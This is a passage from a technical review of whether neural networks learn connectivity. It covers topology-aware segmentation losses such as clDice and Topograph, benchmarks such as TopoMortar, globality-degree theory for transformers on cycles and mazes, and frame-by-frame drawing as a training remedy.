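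The clDice loss of Shit and colleagues compares skeletons, the thin centrelines that remain after a program wears a shape down from its edges. With S for skeleton, V for the full mask, P for prediction and L for the true label, it combines two fractions:

$$T_{prec} = \frac{|S_P \cap V_L|}{|S_P|}, \qquad T_{sens} = \frac{|S_L \cap V_P|}{|S_L|}, \qquad \text{clDice} = \frac{2\,T_{prec}\,T_{sens}}{T_{prec} + T_{sens}}$$

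The first fraction falls when the network predicts vessels that aren't there, and the second falls when it misses real ones. Ordinary thinning algorithms give no gradient, so Shit and colleagues approximate them with repeated minimum and maximum pooling.

If we take the middle row of the vessel in the drawings above as its skeleton, the prediction with the shaved edge covers all seven skeleton pixels, so its clDice is 1. The prediction with the gap covers six of the seven, so its clDice is 0.923, the same as its ordinary Dice score. clDice thus removes the penalty for the harmless error but does not increase the penalty for the gap, because it still counts pixels rather than connections. In a vessel network of 10,000 pixels, three pixels wide throughout, one such gap lowers clDice only from 1 to about 0.99985, but errors along the edges no longer outweigh that drop.

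A clDice of 1 on both the foreground and the background guarantees the right topology, under conditions that make each of them connected. In practice, Shit and colleagues trained on the foreground alone.

*Topograph* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2024) directly detects errors that change a connection. It lays the prediction over the truth and divides the image into connected regions of found vessel, missed vessel, false vessel and correct background. It then builds a graph with these regions as nodes and edges between those that touch. A wrong region is harmless if it touches exactly one region of found vessel and exactly one of correct background; otherwise it is critical.

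In the shaved-edge drawing, the missed pixels touch one piece of vessel and the background, so the loss adds nothing for them. In the drawing with the gap, they touch two pieces of vessel, so they are critical. False vessel pixels are also critical if they bridge two vessels or form an isolated speck that touches no true vessel. For each critical region, the loss adds the average probability that the network gave to the wrong class.

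The Topograph loss is zero only if no critical regions remain, in which case the prediction and the truth have the same components and holes in corresponding positions. This guarantee is stricter than equal Betti numbers. Like all the guarantees above, it applies only to images on which the loss is zero, so a network that reaches zero loss on its training images can still break vessels in new ones.

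### The original results

All these studies reported fewer topological errors. The table gives some of the main results. Betti error is the average difference between the predicted and true number of components or holes, and Betti matching error also accounts for whether the features coincide in space. The studies used different networks, image crops and measures, so the rows are not comparable.

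| Topology loss | Images | Measure | Pixel-wise loss | With topology loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology | Retinal vessels (DRIVE) | Betti error, holes | 3.28 | 1.08 |
| Persistent homology | Roads (Massachusetts) | Betti error, holes | 3.60 | 1.28 |
| Persistent homology | Neuron membranes (ISBI12) | Betti error, holes | 3.19 | 0.43 |
| clDice | Retinal vessels (DRIVE) | Betti error, components | 1.75 | 1.54 |
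| clDice | Roads (Massachusetts) | Betti error, components | 0.49 | 0.31–0.38 |
| Topograph | Roads (Massachusetts) | Betti matching error | 6.62 | 5.64 |
| Topograph | Neuron membranes (CREMI) | Betti matching error | 10.87 | 10.39 |
| Topograph | Brain arteries (TopCoW) | Betti matching error | 0.98 | 0.66 |

On DRIVE, Hu and colleagues cut the hole error by two-thirds while pixel accuracy barely changed, from 95.5% to 95.2%. This supports the explanation that pixel-wise training gives networks too little reason to learn connectivity, since two networks can have almost the same pixel accuracy but differ greatly in how they connect structures.

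The gains depend on the shape of the objects. Lux and colleagues also tested the losses on microscope images of platelets, which contain blobs with other structures inside them. On these images, clDice raised the Betti matching error from 1.61 to 6.41, because blobs have no useful centreline. On images of buildings, the persistent-homology loss had the lowest component error of the six losses compared but the highest Betti matching error. The network trained with it produced about the right number of pieces, but often in the wrong places.

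### Brick walls as a controlled test

New losses tend to win in the studies that introduce them. Valverde and colleagues point out that the usual datasets have few training images or faulty labels, so a loss may help because it copes with those problems rather than because it adds knowledge of topology. They built TopoMortar, published in 2025, to separate these two explanations.

TopoMortar consists of 420 photographs of brick walls, each 512 by 512 pixels, and the network has to label the mortar. The mortar forms a connected structure, and most of the holes in it are bricks. The dataset has 50 training images with carefully corrected labels. Of the 350 test images, 50 show similar walls and 300 are unusual, with shadows, graffiti, different colours, tilted angles or objects in the way.

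Valverde and colleagues trained nnU-Net, a version of U-Net that configures itself for each dataset, ten times with each of eight losses. They then repeated the comparison with simple data augmentation, which gave training images a random hue half of the time. The table shows the Betti error for components under the standard loss and the six topology losses.

| Loss | Similar walls | Unusual walls | Similar walls, random hues | Unusual walls, random hues |
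|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy plus Dice | 3.3 | 197 | 1.9 | 70 |
| clDice | 1.2 | 81 | 0.6 | 17 |
| Skeleton Recall | 3.1 | 180 | 2.0 | 65 |
| Persistent homology | 3.1 | 193 | 2.9 | 85 |
| Warping | 4.2 | 204 | 2.5 | 57 |
| cbDice | 4.2 | 233 | 2.7 | 90 |
| TOPO | 34 | 118 | 20 | 97 |

Of the six, only clDice clearly reduced component errors on similar walls. Skeleton Recall, which rewards a prediction for covering a thickened version of the true skeleton, reduced errors in the number of holes but had little effect on component errors. The persistent-homology loss was barely better than the standard loss, despite its strong results in its original study. Training with it also took 50 hours, compared with 3.1 for clDice and 2.3 for cross-entropy plus Dice.

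TOPO had the second-lowest component error on unusual walls without augmentation, but only because it labelled too much of the image as mortar. If a network marks enough extra pixels, separate pieces merge and the number of components falls. A network can therefore have a low component error and still get the connections wrong.

On unusual walls, random hues reduced the standard loss's component error from 197 to 70, a larger improvement than any topology loss achieved without them. The error with clDice alone was 81. Many of the breaks evidently came from unfamiliar colours rather than a lack of topological knowledge. Combining clDice with random hues gave by far the lowest error.

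Valverde and colleagues found a similar pattern with faulty labels. They trained some networks on labels from an automatic program and others on deliberately distorted ones. They then used self-distillation, in which a network trains on the labels, produces its own softer labels for the same images and trains again on those. On similar walls, this cut the component error of the standard loss from 12.3 to 3.8 with automatic labels and from 6.2 to 2.4 with distorted ones. clDice still had lower errors after self-distillation, at 2.1 and 0.9, although its error with automatic labels had been slightly lower before self-distillation.

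More training data may shrink the advantage of topology losses too. Of the six tested on two sets of retinal photographs, clDice did best on both. On DRIVE, with 13 training images, the component error was 172 with the standard loss and 61 with clDice. On FIVES, with 538 training images, it was 44 and 17. The images also differ in other ways, so training set size may not explain all of the smaller gap.

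Valverde and colleagues conclude that clDice gives networks real topological knowledge, because it kept its advantage after they removed the usual confounding factors. The experiment shows that small datasets and bad labels don't fully explain this advantage. But intact mortar is connected in nearly every wall, so a segmentation network can also do better by learning to fill in short breaks.

### A local rule that competes with topology losses

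*Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* (Valverde, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces breaks without calculating any topology. During training, the method replaces each pixel's score with the worst score among its neighbours of the same true class. For vessel pixels that means the lowest vessel score in a 3 by 3 window, and for background pixels the highest. It then applies an ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy plus Dice.

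Applied to the row of seven vessel pixels above, the rule gives:

```
before   0.9   0.8   0.7   0.3   0.6   0.8   0.95
after    0.8   0.7   0.3   0.3   0.3   0.6   0.8
```

The weak pixel's score now counts three times, and the two highest scores, at the ends of the row, no longer count. In a wide vessel, one weak pixel can count up to nine times. The rule takes three lines of code and adds a few milliseconds to each training step.

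It had the lowest component error on all three medical datasets of tubular structures, where most of the other losses did not beat cross-entropy plus Dice. On FIVES, training on the ordinary and altered scores together reduced the standard loss's error from 10.8 to 6.9. Adding the rule also improved every other loss in the test, including clDice, Skeleton Recall and persistent homology. But it made the results worse on brain scans with very small multiple sclerosis lesions.

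The best window was about as wide as the vessels. In photographs where the typical vessel was 9.7 pixels thick, a 9 by 9 window brought the error down to 4.8. A window that size can span a break across the vessel but is much too small to show where the vessel leads.

These results fit the idea that ordinary training puts too little weight on the pixels that cause breaks. They also show that a network can produce fewer breaks without any training signal about distant connections.

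The same study contradicts TopoMortar's result for clDice on FIVES. In TopoMortar's 2025 comparison, clDice had less than half the component error of the standard loss. In the 2026 study it had more than three times as much (36.6 compared with 10.8), although Valverde and colleagues had tuned its settings for the dataset. Both studies used versions of nnU-Net, and they share two authors. The benefit of a topology loss evidently depends a good deal on the details of training.

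Several studies, including *Preserving instance continuity and length in segmentation through connectivity-aware loss computation* (2025), keep the same network and change only the loss. *Topology Optimization in Medical Image Segmentation with Fast Euler Characteristic* (2025) questions how much any loss can do. It locates topological errors and has a second network rebuild the image features there. It argues that an extra loss term at those places "would be futile", because the features the first network extracted are already wrong. If so, some breaks come from what the network detects in the image rather than from how training weighs the errors.

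### Repaired gaps and the measures that count them

A loss can also repair gaps but make everything thicker. In *ContextLoss*, Schacht, Greving and colleagues (2025) found that missed connections were far more common than false ones in their four datasets, which covered roads, retinal vessels, brain vessels and boundary layers in bone. Their loss identifies each missing stretch of skeleton and gives extra weight to the whole width of the structure around it. It does the same for false connections. They train a network with cross-entropy plus Dice, then fine-tune it briefly with the new loss.

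On retinal vessels, the strongest setting produced 44% less gap error than clDice, but the Dice score fell from 82.2 to 80.6 and the predicted vessels were slightly too thick. In all four datasets, stronger weighting closed more gaps and lowered the Dice score.

The brain-vessel results suggest another drawback. With the strongest setting, gap error fell by more than half compared with cross-entropy plus Dice, but the error in the number of holes rose from 1.28 to 1.83. False connections can create extra loops, so the network may have closed some gaps that should have stayed open. On the roads and retinal vessels, however, hole errors fell along with gap errors, so the loss does more than add connections indiscriminately.

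Researchers can calculate the usual Betti error on small patches so that a missing piece in one part of an image doesn't cancel out an extra piece elsewhere. But if a predicted vessel just outside a patch is too thick, its edge can extend into the patch and count as a separate component. Schacht and colleagues therefore measure gaps by erasing every predicted pixel outside the true vessels and then counting components.

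The new measure avoids that artefact, but it cannot detect false connections between vessels because it erases them before counting. A network that labelled the entire image as vessel would get a perfect score. Schacht and colleagues offer it as a complement to the existing measures, and it is useful only alongside one that penalises false connections.

Choices like these can change which loss appears best. Berger and colleagues found that unsuitable measures, topological flaws in the reference labels, and the choice of adjacency all have a large effect on how segmentation methods rank.

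TopoMortar (Valverde et al.) reports that the labels in CREMI, a set of neuron images, contain many false holes, so a prediction with more wrong holes could get a better score. It also reports that choosing the random seed could make any of the losses look like the best one. Small differences between topology losses on a single dataset are therefore weak evidence. Large differences that recur across datasets, such as the lead of clDice on brick walls under several kinds of label, are harder to dismiss.

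### Closing gaps and finding paths

Better training losses can reduce breaks in predicted vessels and roads, but this doesn't mean that the networks have learned to decide whether a path exists. The training program does the searching. For maximin affinity, it finds the best path between two pixels, and for Topograph it finds the connected regions. The network only receives the resulting corrections during training, and the program doesn't run at test time.

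Turaga and colleagues make this division of labour explicit: their network classifies each link from a cube of tissue 17 voxels wide, and a connected-components algorithm then combines the links over long distances. To save time, they also trained on pairs of voxels less than about 20 voxels apart. They report a dramatic improvement in segmentation over a network trained on single links, but their network never has to trace a neuron from one side of the image to the other.

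A bias towards closing gaps would be enough to explain most of the gains. Real vessels rarely stop and start again a few pixels later, so a network that fills nearly every short gap will usually be right. The thicker predictions of ContextLoss and the success of a 3 by 3 rule both suggest such a bias. The bias is useful for mapping blood vessels accurately, but it would give wrong answers in a maze or a drawing with real gaps.

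Weak penalties also cannot explain the failures on insideness. The pixel labels in that task depend on connectivity, and a network that mistakes the inside of a curve for the outside gets a whole region wrong. Yet most of the networks that Villalobos and colleagues trained on insideness failed on new families of curves. If the task is instead to mark every pixel connected to a starting point, cross-entropy heavily penalises a network for ignoring a one-pixel gap in the middle of a 200-pixel line, because the gap changes the correct label of about 100 pixels.

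To help distinguish a gap-closing bias from an ability to find paths, researchers could test a network on vessel images with equal numbers of apparent and real gaps. In an apparent gap, the vessel continues but blur or poor contrast hides it, while in a real gap of the same length, the vessel stops and clean background is visible. Researchers would count how many gaps of each kind the network closes. A network with only a bias would close both kinds about equally often. A network that closed mostly the apparent gaps would be using evidence in the image, though it could still be looking only at the area around each gap.

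The other test would use the paired drawings described earlier, in which the same gap lies either on the line between A and B or on a different line. The network would receive A as the starting pixel and label every pixel connected to it. One group of networks would train with cross-entropy alone and another with a topology loss added. A network that ignores short gaps would mark B as connected in both drawings of a pair and score 50% on B. A topology loss could in principle help, because a network that labels pixels beyond a gap without filling it marks two separate pieces where the correct labeling has one.

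The test drawings should include winding paths that are longer than any in training and made by a different generator. If the topology loss reduced breaks in vessels but left accuracy on B near 50%, the improvement on vessels would reflect a learned bias. If accuracy also rose on the long paths, and stayed high when gaps appeared where no training image had one, the loss would have helped the network learn something closer to connectivity.

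## The case that any network struggles when no small part of the image is informative

In an ordinary photograph, a small patch often helps identify the object. A patch that shows whiskers makes "cat" a much better guess, and a network can build on that clue. A connectivity task can be designed so that no small patch helps, because the answer depends on how many distant pieces fit together. In *Chain-of-Sketch*, Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes such tasks hard to learn from examples. If they are right, the difficulty isn't specific to convolution.

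The experiments use vision transformers, which split an image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others in every layer. Even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners of the image, so a narrow receptive field can't explain the models' failures.

### The globality degree

Suppose an image has N patches, X₁ to X_N, and a label Y. Lotfi and colleagues define the globality degree as the smallest k for which some set of k patches satisfies

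$$I(X_{i_1}, \ldots, X_{i_k}; Y) \ge \alpha$$

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the patches reduce uncertainty about the label. For a yes-or-no label with equally likely answers, it ranges from 0 bits if the patches provide no information about the label to 1 bit if they determine it. The threshold α sets how much information the patches must provide to count as informative.

In the cycles task, each image contains 2n nodes joined by 2n straight lines. The lines form either one cycle through all the nodes or two separate cycles of n nodes each, and the network has to classify which. With n = 3, the drawing is either one six-node cycle or two triangles, with the nodes in random order.

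If we look at only two nodes, we can see whether a line joins them. Six of the 15 possible pairs are joined in either kind of drawing, so this tells us nothing. There are 20 ways to choose three nodes, and here the counts differ:

| Lines among the three nodes | One six-node cycle | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| One | 12 | 18 |
| Two | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 2 |

If three nodes in a six-node drawing have two lines among them, the drawing must contain one cycle, and if they have three lines, it must contain two. On average, three nodes provide about 0.27 bits of information about the number of cycles. Counted in nodes, the globality degree is therefore 3 for any threshold up to that value. More generally, in a drawing of 2n nodes, any n − 1 nodes and the lines among them have the same distribution whether there is one cycle or two. With 24 nodes, a network that combines information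 from only 11 of them can therefore do no better than chance.

This bound is on the number of nodes, while the definition uses the number of patches. A patch where several lines cross contains pieces of several connections, so fewer than n patches may be enough.

### Why small steps don't help

Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change lowers the average loss over the training images. If a few patches correlate with the label, strengthening the weights that respond to them lowers the loss slightly, and later steps can build on this. In the cycles task, a feature that depends on fewer than n nodes predicts the label no better than chance. The loss starts to fall only when the network combines at least n nodes in a useful way, so until then it has almost no gradient to follow.

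Lotfi and colleagues expect the difficulty of learning to grow roughly as N^k/α, where N is the number of patches in the image and k, the globality degree, is the number of patches the network needs together to get useful information. Their vision transformers divide each image into 196 patches, so N^k is 196 if a single patch is informative and about 57 trillion if the network needs six together.

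Ringel and de Bem found a related obstacle, the "wall of noise", in their maze networks. It gets worse as information has to cross more layers, whereas the difficulty caused by uninformative patches would remain even if every patch were one layer from every other.

A label can depend on many patches and still have a low globality degree. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with images in which a handwritten digit points to a row of four small photographs, each of a plane or a car. In one version, the label records whether most of the photographs in the row show the same kind of object as the first. In the other, it records whether that kind appears an even or odd number of times. Both labels depend on the whole row, but seeing part of it helps predict the majority label, while a single hidden photograph can reverse the odd-or-even label.

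A vision transformer with 86 million parameters learned the majority version, but neither it nor larger models with 307 and 632 million parameters learned the other version from the labels alone. Both versions used the same kind of images and neither involved connectivity, so this is good evidence that the obstacle is general.

### The theorem and the conjecture

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) introduced the globality degree in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, which studies transformers that read a graph as a list of connections in text. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They also prove that the cycles task has a globality degree of at least n.

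The conjecture remains unproved, but Abbe and colleagues prove that learning fails in one variant of the task. In this variant, 3n nodes form either one long cycle or three cycles of length n. The input has n blocks, each specifying how three strands continue to the next three nodes. The strands may swap places in any block, and there are three cycles exactly when every strand returns to its own starting point.

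The proof relies on symmetry. The transformer starts with random codes for the positions in the text, so it has no reason to prefer one order of the blocks to another. If it could learn this task, it could learn the version with the blocks in any other order just as easily. But exchanging neighbouring blocks at random gives versions whose labels are almost unrelated to one another. Their average squared overlap is at most

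$$8 \cdot 2^{-n/3}$$

which halves whenever n grows by three. No single function can match more than a tiny share of these versions, so the gradient is almost the same as it would be with random labels.

The theorem covers transformers of polynomial size that start from random weights. It doesn't cover convolutional networks, whose kernels already encode which pixels are neighbours. Abbe and colleagues also note that transformers can compute connectivity if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input size, so the theorem doesn't mean that transformers can't represent the answer.

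Their experiments on the original cycles task fit the conjecture. They trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, and training time rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model did not learn cycles with n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps.

On random directed graphs with 24 nodes and 24 connections, a transformer reached about 80% accuracy at deciding whether a path exists, but this result is misleading. A simple rule gets 82%: answer "no" if no connection leaves the first node or none enters the second. The transformer relied on much the same rule, and its accuracy fell to 50% on graphs made only of cycles. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learn connectivity more easily on directed grids than on separate chains. On such a grid, comparing the coordinates of two nodes is enough to tell whether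 a path exists.

### Vision transformers on cycles, strings and mazes

Lotfi and colleagues built image datasets with few such clues. The strings task has the same structure as the cycles task, but smooth, tangled curves replace the straight lines and the nodes are invisible. In the maze tasks, the network has to decide whether a path connects a blue start cell to a red end cell. The mazes are square or circular.

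To make a maze, their program first connects all the cells without loops, so that exactly one route joins any two of them. It then picks two cells joined by a long route and adds one wall, which splits the maze in two. The wall blocks the route in unsolvable mazes and stands elsewhere in solvable ones. As in the paired drawings described earlier, the unsolvable mazes contain the same kind of long route as the solvable ones, but with a single obstruction.

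Lotfi and colleagues trained vision transformers of four sizes, from 22 million to 632 million parameters, with one label per image. Each dataset had a million training images, split evenly between the two answers. None of the models did better than chance on cycles of 24 nodes, strings with 20 hidden nodes, or square mazes 32 cells wide.

Pretraining helped only with the smaller cycles. A vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, pretrained on images and captions from the internet, learned the 12-node task, but its accuracy fell to chance as the number of nodes grew. The same kind of network trained from scratch failed even on the simplest version tested. Pretraining doesn't change how much information the patches contain, so what a network can learn depends on its starting weights as well as the globality degree. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes random starting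 weights.

Lotfi and colleagues also started from the pretrained network and hid random patches during both training and testing. The network still did well on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with 90% of the patches hidden, but it learned nothing on 12-node cycles once 30% were hidden.

They conclude that the cycles task needs at least 70% of the patches, on average, to provide even minimal information. That claim is too strong, because by their own analysis six of the 12 nodes provide some information. The lines are also straight and cross many patches, so a careful solver could reconstruct many of the hidden stretches. The test shows that cycles are much harder to learn from partial images than ImageNet is, but it measures only how much this network can learn, which may be much less than the information in the visible patches.

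### GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini in mid-2025

The June 2025 revision of the study by Lotfi and colleagues includes tests of three OpenAI models that accept both images and text. Each model answered questions about 1,000 images per task without running code. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error is about three percentage points.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, 6 nodes | 61.9% | 68.9% | 63.4% |
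| Cycles, 8 nodes | 51.6% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Cycles, 10 nodes | 49.9% | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Maze, 4 by 4 | 50.6% | 55.3% | 52.4% |
| Maze, 6 by 6 | 48.4% | 49.4% | 51.2% |

Showing the models four solved examples first did not help consistently. Stronger models have come out since.

These scores are weaker evidence for the explanation than the training experiments are. The prompts asked the models to reason before answering, so a model could have listed the lines and followed them one by one. It would still have failed if it misread which nodes a line joined. The test doesn't distinguish such misreadings from difficulty combining many pieces of information.

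### Drawing the connected region

As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose training the network to draw the solution as well as give the answer. In the cycles task, the network colours the cycle that passes through the rightmost node, and in a maze, it colours the cells reachable from the start. An extra layer turns each patch's features into pixels, and a squared-error loss compares every pixel with the correct drawing.

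Large enough vision transformers trained with a single finished drawing as the target learned the 24-node cycles and both kinds of maze, but no model of any size learned the strings task.

The drawing helps because parts of it are easy. The rightmost node always gets coloured, and its two neighbours can be found by following the lines that leave it. Once the network has learned these, colouring the next two nodes takes only a little more information. Lotfi and colleagues observed that, during training, the network first coloured the rightmost node, then its neighbours, and then roughly two more nodes at a time. In the mazes, the coloured area spread outwards from the start as training went on, although the network received only finished drawings as targets.

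Mathematicians have proved a similar effect, called the staircase phenomenon, for simpler functions. If each x is 1 or −1 at random, the product x₁x₂⋯x_k is hard to learn for large k, because any k − 1 of the values reveal nothing about it. But the sum

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \cdots + x_1x_2\cdots x_k$$

is easy. A network can learn the first term by itself, and after that each further term involves only one new variable.

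The network learns in an order that resembles flood fill, but the spreading happens over the course of training. The trained network produces the whole drawing in a single pass through 12 to 32 layers.

### Why one frame at a time works better

Lotfi and colleagues also trained a network to make the drawing in stages, running repeatedly on its own output. At each step it receives an image and produces the next frame, an answer, and a signal for whether to stop. In each new frame, the network colours up to two more nodes in the cycles task, or the cells up to ten steps further along in a maze. Each new frame depends only on the previous one, because the network keeps no other record of earlier steps.

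During training, half of the input frames are correct and the other half are generated by the network itself. This teaches it to cope with its own small errors.

This version learned every task, including the strings, often with smaller networks. On the circular mazes, its 22-million-parameter network was over 30 percentage points more accurate than the single-drawing version of the same size.

The difference was also large on cases harder than those in training. Both versions scored at least 99.8% on new images like their training images, but their accuracy on harder ones was:

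| Trained on | Tested on | Single drawing | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles of 12 nodes | Larger cycles | 64.8% | 88.2% |
| Square mazes with short routes | Square mazes with long routes | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| Circular mazes with short routes | Circular mazes with long routes | 63.0% | 96.9% |

In the training mazes, connected cells were at most 30 steps apart, so three frames were enough to join them. A longer route needs more frames, but in each one the network only has to colour the cells just beyond the coloured area, which it has already learned to do. A network that produces the finished drawing in one pass has no such step to repeat.

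Another test on the cycles supports this explanation. One network was trained with the same series of frames as targets but predicted them all at once from the original image. It scored 64.8% on larger cycles, the same as the network with a single drawing as its target, so the extra targets don't account for the improvement. Other details of the method mattered less. Accuracy was 85.2% when the network trained only on correct frames, and 80.9% when it ran for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping on its own.

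The result agrees with the experiment in which Villalobos and colleagues taught a small recurrent network a single spreading step and then ran it on whole images. In both cases, though, the researchers supplied the correct steps, computed by a program that solved the task, so the networks learned to carry out a procedure that people already knew. Abbe and colleagues prove that, in their three-strand variant, giving a transformer room for intermediate steps doesn't help if its training doesn't include the correct steps.

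Video generators work in a loosely similar way. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) calls their step-by-step solutions to mazes and other puzzles "chain-of-frames". But *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) found that success with a single video drops sharply once a maze needs a path of 12 steps, and that longer mazes require several videos in sequence.

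### When the pixel labels record connectivity

The single finished drawing is a set of pixel labels, which the network learns with a pixel-wise loss. This remedy is close to ordinary segmentation, and it worked for networks that had learned nothing from one label per image. That success is hard to reconcile with the idea that pixel-wise training is itself the problem.

The content of the labels seems to matter more. The labels in these drawings, like those in the insideness task, depend on connections, so a network that ignores connections gets large areas wrong.

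The drawings also provide far more training signal than a single yes or no, which could explain part of the benefit. A control could colour the whole image blue if the maze is solvable and red if it isn't. This target has as many pixel labels but no easy part to learn first, so it should help very little if the staircase explanation is right.

The explanation also fits some of the earlier failures better than others. A network that labels every pixel as inside or outside a curve has an easy place to start, because pixels at the edge of the image are always outside. Most of the designs that Villalobos and colleagues trained learned their training curves but failed on other families of curves, so a missing first step can't be why they failed. The single-drawing networks failed in a similar way, scoring perfectly on mazes with short routes and close to chance on mazes with longer ones.

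Ringel and de Bem's maze classifiers, which had one label per image, are a better match. But they also failed to use the distance from the start to the centre, a clue that remained in the balanced dataset.

### Easy cases in the training data

The difficulty depends on the training examples as well as the task. Lotfi and colleagues excluded mazes with nearby endpoints, which would have given the network easier examples to learn from first. When Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on a mix of cycles tasks of every size from n = 2 to n = 7, it began to learn the largest size within 30,000 steps. Training on that size alone had made no progress in 100,000 steps. Gradually moving from small cycles to large ones also worked. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for a related kind of task: the useful part of the gradient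 shrinks rapidly as the number of reasoning steps grows, unless training starts with easy problems and makes them harder in stages.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained with a label for every pair of nodes in a graph, much as segmentation networks are trained with a label for every pixel. A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs labeled every pair correctly in nearly all new random graphs, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains.

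Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity if no shortest path between connected nodes is longer than 3^L steps, or nine steps for two layers. Longer paths in the training data push the network towards a shortcut based on how many connections each node has, because it can't get such distant pairs of nodes right by following paths. When the researchers removed graphs with such paths from the training data, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the separate chains as well.

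Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer version, which can follow paths of up to three steps, did not generalise to three-step chains when its training graphs contained only shorter paths. It did best when the longest training paths were exactly three steps long. Villalobos and colleagues similarly found that their recurrent networks generalised best when trained on images of intermediate size.

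## Whether convolution itself is the cause

If convolution prevents networks from learning connectivity, then networks without it should do better on the same images, and convolutional networks should keep failing even when the images offer no shortcuts. In 2024, *Teaching deep networks to see shape* removed the shortcuts from a simpler problem to test whether networks that classified objects by colour and texture could use shape at all. When trained on images of plain grey rectangles, Ls and Ts, the networks learned to classify by shape, so their earlier preference for colour and texture was a shortcut rather than a defect in the architecture.

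For connectivity, the evidence so far is mixed. ResNet18 stayed close to chance when all the percolation images had the same density, but the vision transformers that Lotfi and colleagues trained on cycles and mazes did no better than chance either. ResNet-50 failed Pathfinder in 2018 but solved it in 2019, so a failure can also come from the training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists four things that determine what is easy for a network to learn: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. A comparison isolates the effect of architecture only if the other three stay the same.

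### A topological dataset without shortcuts

The most direct comparison is in *Mitigating data bias and ensuring reliable evaluation of AI models* (July 2025). Zhou, Liu and colleagues built a set of topological images that they consider free of shortcuts and trained convolutional networks and transformers on it. The convolutional networks did better, which the team calls unexpected because researchers usually regard them as weak at global tasks.

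They call their method shortcut hull learning. A shortcut here is an unintended correlation between images and labels that comes from how a dataset was built. The method describes all such correlations in a common probabilistic form and looks for them by training a varied set of models. Different architectures tend to pick up different clues, so together they should find more than any single model would. This broadens the check described earlier, in which a simple classifier receives only density, distance and local patterns. It has the same limit, since it can find only the clues that at least one of its models learns.

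A program generates the images in *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025). It starts with a grid of n by n nodes and draws a spanning tree, a set of links that joins all the nodes without forming a loop. Every possible tree is equally likely. Each node becomes a block of 3 by 3 pixels, and the whole image is 4n + 1 pixels wide. The easiest images have 7 by 7 nodes and are 29 pixels wide. Even that grid has about 2 × 10¹⁹ spanning trees, far too many to memorise. The images fall into three classes with different topology.

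Zhou and colleagues prefer these images to mazes with marked endpoints. They argue that a maze is a less global task because a network needs to find only one route if the points are connected, although it has to rule out every route if they are disconnected. This objection is weak for mazes like those of Lotfi and colleagues, where a single long route joins the two cells and the network has to follow all of it.

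They also argue that the images leave no local shortcut because topology doesn't depend on local features, but this is too strong, since local counts give the Euler number (components minus holes). A spanning tree on 49 nodes has 48 links. Removing one link splits the tree in two, and adding one creates a loop. If the classes differed in this way, a network could tell them apart by counting links, each of which is visible in a small window. Convolution is well suited to such a count, so the convolutional models could have performed best without following any connection.

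Moving a link, instead of adding or removing one, would keep networks from relying on this count. If the program takes out one link and puts it back where it closes a loop, the drawing has two components and one hole but still has 48 links. If convolutional networks led on images like these, that would be much stronger evidence that they had learned something global.

Networks that don't process images also struggle with topology. *MANTRA* (2024) tested networks on more than 43,000 surfaces and 250,000 three-dimensional manifolds, all built from triangles or tetrahedra. Networks designed for these building blocks generally did better than networks that use only points and edges, but both kinds struggled with simple topological properties. Convolution over a pixel grid can't be the reason, but many such networks pass information only between neighbours, so locality could still be part of the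 problem.

### Counting holes in four dimensions

Hannouch and Chalup (2023), in *Topology Estimation of Simulated 4D Image Data*, trained a convolutional network to output Betti numbers directly. Their images have four dimensions, like a series of 3D scans over time, and each is a solid block with cavities cut out of it. Each block has four Betti numbers. β₀ counts components, as before, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ count three kinds of hole.

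The network's accuracy averaged 82.4% over the four Betti numbers. But every block is a single piece, so β₀ is always 1, and the network always got it right. Accuracy over the other three averaged 76.5%, still far above chance, since each can take up to 17 values.

The original images were 128 cells long in each dimension, too large for Hannouch and Chalup's hardware. They therefore kept only every fourth cell in each direction, which made the images 256 times smaller, and trained the network on the smaller images with the labels of the originals. Shrinking images this way often closes narrow gaps or breaks thin walls. When they calculated the topology of the small images exactly, only 6.8% still had all four of their original Betti numbers.

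One trained network nevertheless got all four numbers right on 68% of 1,000 new images, although only 7.5% of the shrunken images still had the topology that their labels described. For at least 60% of the images, the network gave the right label even though shrinking had changed the topology, so it can't have been computing the topology of its input.

A substitute was available because all the cavities came from four standard shapes, each of which adds a fixed amount to the Betti numbers:

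| Shape of the cavity | Adds to β₁ | Adds to β₂ | Adds to β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thickened circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thickened sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thickened torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A block with cavities shaped like two balls, a thickened circle and a thickened torus has β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 4. A network that recognises the four shapes and adds up their contributions gets these numbers without tracing how anything connects. Hannouch and Chalup gave all four shapes the same range of volumes, so volume alone doesn't reveal the shape. But the cavities are always at least 6.5 cells apart, which makes them easy to count. Convolution suits this task because the same kernels can detect a shape wherever it appears.

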